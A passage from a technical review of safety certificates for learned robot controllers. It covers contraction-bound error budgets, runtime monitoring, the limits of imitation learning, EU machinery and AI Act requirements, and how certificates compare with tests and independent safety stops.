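They trained the policy in simulation, then continued training it on the bench for 160 episodes of 1,800 steps each, or about 48 minutes at 100 steps per second (our calculation). The table shows the root-mean-square force error in newtons for a sinusoidal reference with an amplitude of 300 N.

| Controller | 0.5 Hz | 1 Hz | 1.5 Hz | 2 Hz |
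|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on hardware | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Policy trained in simulation only | 5.3 | 6.8 | 10.2 | 13.0 |
| Fixed gains | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 13.0 |

Hardware training reduced the error by 12% to 14% at the three higher frequencies compared with training in simulation alone. At 0.5 Hz it made almost no difference, and fixed gains did much better. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

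It is also unclear how much of the safety during training came from the filter. After the failures at high gains, the researchers restricted the policy to proportional gains between 15 and 90 and integral gains between 5 and 15. The upper limits are the gains of the fixed-gain controller, which they already knew to be stable. They report less oscillation and chattering with the filter than without it, but these limits kept the policy away from the gains at which the filter had failed.

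## Assessing a contraction guarantee as safety evidence

A supplier who calls a learned controller "certified" may have proved the contraction inequality over a region, or may only have trained with a contraction term until the loss was small. The handstand robot in the previous section was also called certified, although the theorem as printed would certify even a system whose trajectories move apart. An assessor needs to replace the word with a claim that measurements could contradict, such as "in this region, with model error below this limit, the robot stays within 0.3 m of its reference".

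### Ten questions for the supplier

The order matters. A contraction rate, for instance, has no practical meaning until the assessor knows the region on which it holds.

1. Which model does the proof use? Ask for the equations, the parameter values and the network files, and check that the robot runs the same files. Rounding the weights to fit a small processor produces a different controller.
2. Which region does it cover? The answer should give a range, with units, for every state variable and for the references the planner may issue. Logs of normal operation show how often the robot leaves those ranges.
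3. Is it a proof or a set of samples? A proof should come with a program that the assessor can rerun. For samples, ask how many there were and how the engineer drew them. A theorem that assumes training found the best possible policy, as CARL's does, does not cover the policy that training actually produced.
4. What are λ and κ? Both have to come from the same metric on the same region. Ask how the supplier weighed metres against radians, because κ depends on it.
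5. Do trajectories stay in the region? Look for a proof of forward invariance, or for a check in the planner that keeps every reference far enough from the edge. The quadrotor certificate of Harapanahalli and colleagues needs the planner check.
6. What happens at the actuator limits? The verified control law should include them. If it does not, the supplier has to show that the reference control plus the largest correction stays within the limits.
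7. Does the guarantee hold at the real update rate and with the real delay? For dx/dt = u, the law u = −kx contracts for every positive k. But if the controller holds each input for T seconds, the state diverges once kT exceeds 2 (our own derivation). Ask for a proof about the sampled system, or for a delay measured on the robot and included in the error bound.
8. Where does the state come from? Most proofs assume that the controller receives the true state, so the supplier needs a bound on the estimation error under working conditions. Tsukamoto and colleagues list contraction results for state estimators and for delayed communication, but someone has to have applied them to this robot. A metric trained on data with little noise may also fail on a noisy robot, as Maitan and colleagues suspect of their hydraulic filter.
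9. Where does the bound on model error come from? Ask which loads, surfaces and speeds the measurements covered, and whether the supplier tested the bound on data that played no part in fitting the model.
10. What happens after wear or a change of load? The answer should name the changes that the bound already covers, the measurement that would reveal a larger one, and what the robot does then.

### A path 0.30 m from a shelf

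Suppose a planned path leaves 0.30 m between the side of a robot and a shelf. The supplier states κ = 3 and λ = 1 per second, and the robot starts within 0.02 m of its reference. If the model error never exceeds ε, the tube derived earlier limits the tracking error to

κ exp(−λt) · 0.02 + (κε/λ)(1 − exp(−λt))

The weights exp(−λt) and 1 − exp(−λt) add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of 0.06 m and 3ε, and it cannot exceed the larger of the two. In general, the error never exceeds

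κ · max(initial error, ε/λ)

The robot therefore stays clear of the shelf if ε is at most 0.10 m/s and the bounds on κ, λ and ε hold everywhere within 0.30 m of the reference.

Both the 0.02 and the 0.10 cover every state variable, not only position. If the supplier treats one radian as equal to one metre, an initial heading error of 0.11 radians already allows a deviation of 0.33 m (our calculation).

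Several ordinary imperfections count toward the 0.10 m/s. The table gives our own estimates of three contributions, assuming the robot travels at 1 m/s and the feedback changes its velocity by up to 4 m/s for each metre of apparent error.

| Imperfection | Size | Contribution to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Position estimate | off by 0.01 m | 0.04 m/s |
| Delay | 0.05 s, while the tracking error changes by up to 0.3 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
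| Worn wheels | 2% smaller than in the model | 0.02 m/s |

Together the entries add up to 0.12 m/s, which widens the tube to 0.36 m, although no single entry would look alarming in a test report. The delay entry also assumes that the controller compares each measurement with the reference for the same instant. If it instead compares a measurement that is 0.05 seconds old with the current reference, the apparent error is wrong by 0.05 m, which contributes 0.20 m/s, twice the allowance.

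Replanning can also invalidate the claim. Suppose the robot is 0.15 m off course when the planner issues a new path. If the new path continues from the old reference state, the geodesic distance does not change at the switch and the old bound still applies. If the new path starts elsewhere, a gap of 0.15 m at the switch allows a deviation of 0.45 m (our own derivation).

### Monitoring the prediction error

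The robot can check the limit on ε as it drives. A monitor can continuously take the change the sensors measured over the last T seconds, subtract the change the model predicted, and divide by T. The result is the average model error over that interval, plus noise.

The interval T has to be long enough to suppress the measurement noise. If each position measurement can be off by 1 mm, the difference between two of them can be off by 2 mm. This error alone can produce a reading of 0.10 m/s when T = 0.02 seconds, but at most 0.01 m/s when T = 0.2 seconds, so with the longer interval the monitor can raise an alarm at 0.09 m/s.

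The longer interval delays the alarm. Suppose the model error has been at most 0.05 m/s for some time, making the tube 0.15 m wide, and a wet patch of floor then raises the error to 0.20 m/s. The bound reaches 0.30 m after 0.41 seconds. The alarm can take up to 0.12 seconds, leaving 0.29 seconds, but a robot braking from 1 m/s at 2 m/s² needs 0.5 seconds to stop (our own arithmetic). This robot would have to travel more slowly or keep a wider clearance.

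Some failures barely change the monitor's reading. If the position estimate drifts sideways at 0.01 m/s, the reading is only a tenth of the monitor's limit, but after 30 seconds the estimate is off by 0.30 m. If the speed measurement comes from encoders on the worn wheels, it has the same 2% error as the model, so comparing the two does not reveal the error. The monitor should use the input that the controller commanded, because using the input that the motor delivered would hide the fact that the motor had reached its limit.

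A low reading does not confirm κ or λ either. A second check can test them. The monitor starts a number r at 0.06 and updates it with

dr/dt = −r + 3 · (measured model error)

If the supplier's constants are right, the tracking error should stay below r, apart from noise and errors that last less than the interval. A tracking error above r while the prediction error is low suggests that one of the constants is wrong (our own derivation). Neither check covers the floor ahead of the robot, where the model may be less accurate.

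### What a tracking bound leaves out

A controller that tracks well will follow an unsafe path closely. If the planner routes the robot through a shelf that is missing from its map, a smaller tube makes the collision more certain. The path may also be one that the robot can't follow according to the model, such as a sharp corner at full speed. The mismatch between the path and the model then adds to the model error. In the shelf example, a mismatch of 0.04 m/s leaves 0.06 m/s for everything else (our own derivation).

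Errors in locating obstacles reduce the clearance directly. If the shelf is 0.05 m closer than the map shows, the limit on ε falls from 0.10 to 0.083 m/s. People are a bigger problem than a misplaced shelf because they move. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses the 0.30 m clearance in 0.19 seconds, and the contraction inequality does not account for them.

Impacts violate the inequality itself because they make velocity jump. If two identical robots approach a wall at 1 m/s, one 0.05 m behind the other, and rebound at 0.5 m/s, their velocities differ by 1.5 m/s between the two impacts. With κ = 3, a starting gap of 0.05 should never exceed 0.15. Tsukamoto and colleagues point to extensions of contraction theory for hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with jumps, but a certificate for smooth dynamics does not automatically cover such systems.

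Even steady contact needs a separate bound on force. In Maitan and colleagues' test bench, a cylinder pushes against a spring with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, so by our calculation a position error of 5 mm changes the force by 100 N. Their controller tracks force for this reason, but the cylinder always pushed against the same spring, so the tests provide no evidence about sudden contact.

### Policies that imitate demonstrations or act from images

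In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce the actions that an expert took in recorded states. Training measures the network's mistakes only in those states. In operation, a small mistake takes the robot to a slightly different state, where the next mistake may be larger.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that these mistakes can grow exponentially even in a system that looks safe. In their setting, the robot is incrementally stable both without any input and under the expert's control, but the learner does not know the dynamics. A simpler example of our own shows the difficulty. Take

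x_{k+1} = 0.9x_k + bu_k, with b either 1 or −1

The expert applies u = −0.5x if b = 1 and u = 0.5x if b = −1, which shrinks x by 60% per step. With the wrong law, x grows by 40% per step, and a deviation of 0.001 exceeds 1 after 21 steps. Demonstrations in which x stays at zero do not reveal the sign of b. With no input, x would decay for either sign, but Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of systems in which applying no input imitates the expert badly, and no simple policy is both stable and accurate for all of them.

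The theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, does not depend on the state. For each such algorithm, the family contains a system on which the error in operation after H steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling set by the policy's smoothness. At 20 actions per second, 1.05ᴴ is about 130 after 5 seconds and 17,000 after 10 (our arithmetic). An assessor therefore cannot accept a low training error as evidence of stability, although the result is a worst case over a family of systems and does not predict that a particular robot will fail.

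According to the same paper, if the learned policy's closed loop is incrementally stable, the error in operation is at most a fixed multiple of the training error, however long the task lasts. A contraction proof can establish this stability, but it requires a model of the dynamics, which pure imitation does not. Demonstrations that spread widely enough around the expert's path also prevent the growth in error. If the robot is unstable without feedback, as a drone is, the paper shows that no algorithm can prevent this growth in the worst case using demonstrations alone.

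Popular imitation policies often fall outside the theorem's conditions. Some commit to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies generate actions by a random process that depends on the state. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain imitation, and committing to four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. But both features complicate certification. A robot that commits to eight actions at 20 per second runs for 0.4 seconds without feedback, and a random policy has no single closed loop on which to test the usual inequality.

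Camera images add another obstacle because the closed-loop Jacobian then includes the rate at which every pixel changes as the robot moves. That rate depends on the lighting and the background, and it jumps when one object passes behind another. An engineer can avoid this calculation by having a network estimate the state from the image and treating the network's error like the estimation error in the shelf example. But the guarantee then needs a bound on that error that holds in every scene the robot may encounter, and good results on a set of test images do not establish one.

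In a more practical design, the image policy proposes a short path and a certified controller follows it. The path has to satisfy the model, so a filter may need to adjust or reject it. The certificate then covers only the tracking, and other safeguards have to cover the choice of path, including the possibility that it leads towards a person.

### What current rules require

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the text on EUR-Lex, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and the manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment. Autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" must also not act outside their "defined task and movement space" and must be correctable at all times. Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related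 decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. In our reading, a verified region and a tracking tube could help a manufacturer define a movement space and show that the machine stays in it.

As the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises, an outside body has to assess any self-evolving component that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues the term covers trained networks even if they stop learning before deployment. That reading would bring certifiers more work, but a manufacturer who assumes the opposite takes a risk. A learned tracking controller may fall outside this requirement if a separate scanner and brake perform the safety function.

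An amending regulation on EUR-Lex, in force since 27 July 2026, changed the dates in the EU AI Act. The rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under EU safety laws. Most of these rules no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

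The amendment also specifies when AI counts as a safety component under the Act. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that moves a heavy arm near people would therefore normally count as a safety component, even if the manufacturer trained it only to improve accuracy.

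Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards until 2028. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record to show the driver why. The recording duty in the Machinery Regulation would partly fill this gap if the braking system counts as self-evolving. But the records serve only to show conformity to a national authority on request, so the driver would have no right to them under that provision. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, expects the real effect to depend on what the Commission writes into the new requirements.

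These EU provisions on control systems, machinery categories and AI in machinery do not mention contraction metrics, Lyapunov functions or any other stability certificate. A manufacturer can use such a certificate to support the risk assessment, but it does not create the legal presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard.

ISO 10218:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, with one part on the robots and another on the applications and cells built around them. It does not cover drones. ISO sells the text, so a supplier who cites the standard to support a certificate should show the assessor the exact clause.

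### Certificates beside tests and safety stops

A certificate is most useful for failures that tests are unlikely to find. After 299 runs without a collision, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of similar runs end in one. For a robot that makes 100 runs a day, that still allows almost one collision a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about three million collision-free runs, by our calculation. A proof covers every state in its region. After a software update, a computer can repeat the proof, but the old test runs no longer apply to the new controller.

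A certificate also gives the planner an explicit bound on tracking error. Many factory robots work safely behind fences without such bounds, so Tsukamoto and colleagues go too far in calling them "almost essential" for safe control in practice. The claim is more convincing for robots that share space with people or shelves, where somebody has to choose a clearance and should be able to justify it.

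The main argument against relying on certificates is that an error in the model or the mathematics can invalidate them. Several of the papers discussed in earlier sections have a wrong sign or an inverted ratio in a central formula, and few assessors have time to rederive a theorem. Certificates can also waste space. If the true error never exceeds 0.10 m but the tube extends 0.30 m to each side, a warehouse aisle with shelves on both sides must be 0.40 m wider than necessary. Tests on the physical robot catch errors in both the model and the mathematics, and they include the sensors, delays and wear that a proof usually leaves out. An assessor should therefore ask for test runs designed to exceed the bound, with the heaviest load, worn tyres and the sharpest references the planner can produce.

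An independent safety stop does not depend on the learned controller being correct. A scanner that cuts drive power when a person comes too close works equally well with a contracting controller and an unstable one, as long as it uses its own sensors and the controller cannot override it. The Machinery Regulation also requires that nothing prevent a machine from stopping after a stop command. A contraction certificate does not justify shortening the scanner's range, because a robot moving at 1 m/s that takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s² still travels 0.35 m before it stops (our own arithmetic).

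Some robots, such as drones and walking robots, can't stop safely by cutting power because they would fall. Their emergency response must itself be a controlled manoeuvre, such as a slow vertical landing for a drone, and it has to work when something else has already failed. A certificate may be more useful for the controller that performs this manoeuvre than for the main controller. The manoeuvre needs only a narrow range of speeds and tilts, so the certificate is easier to verify, and engineers can measure the model error in that range with far fewer flights.
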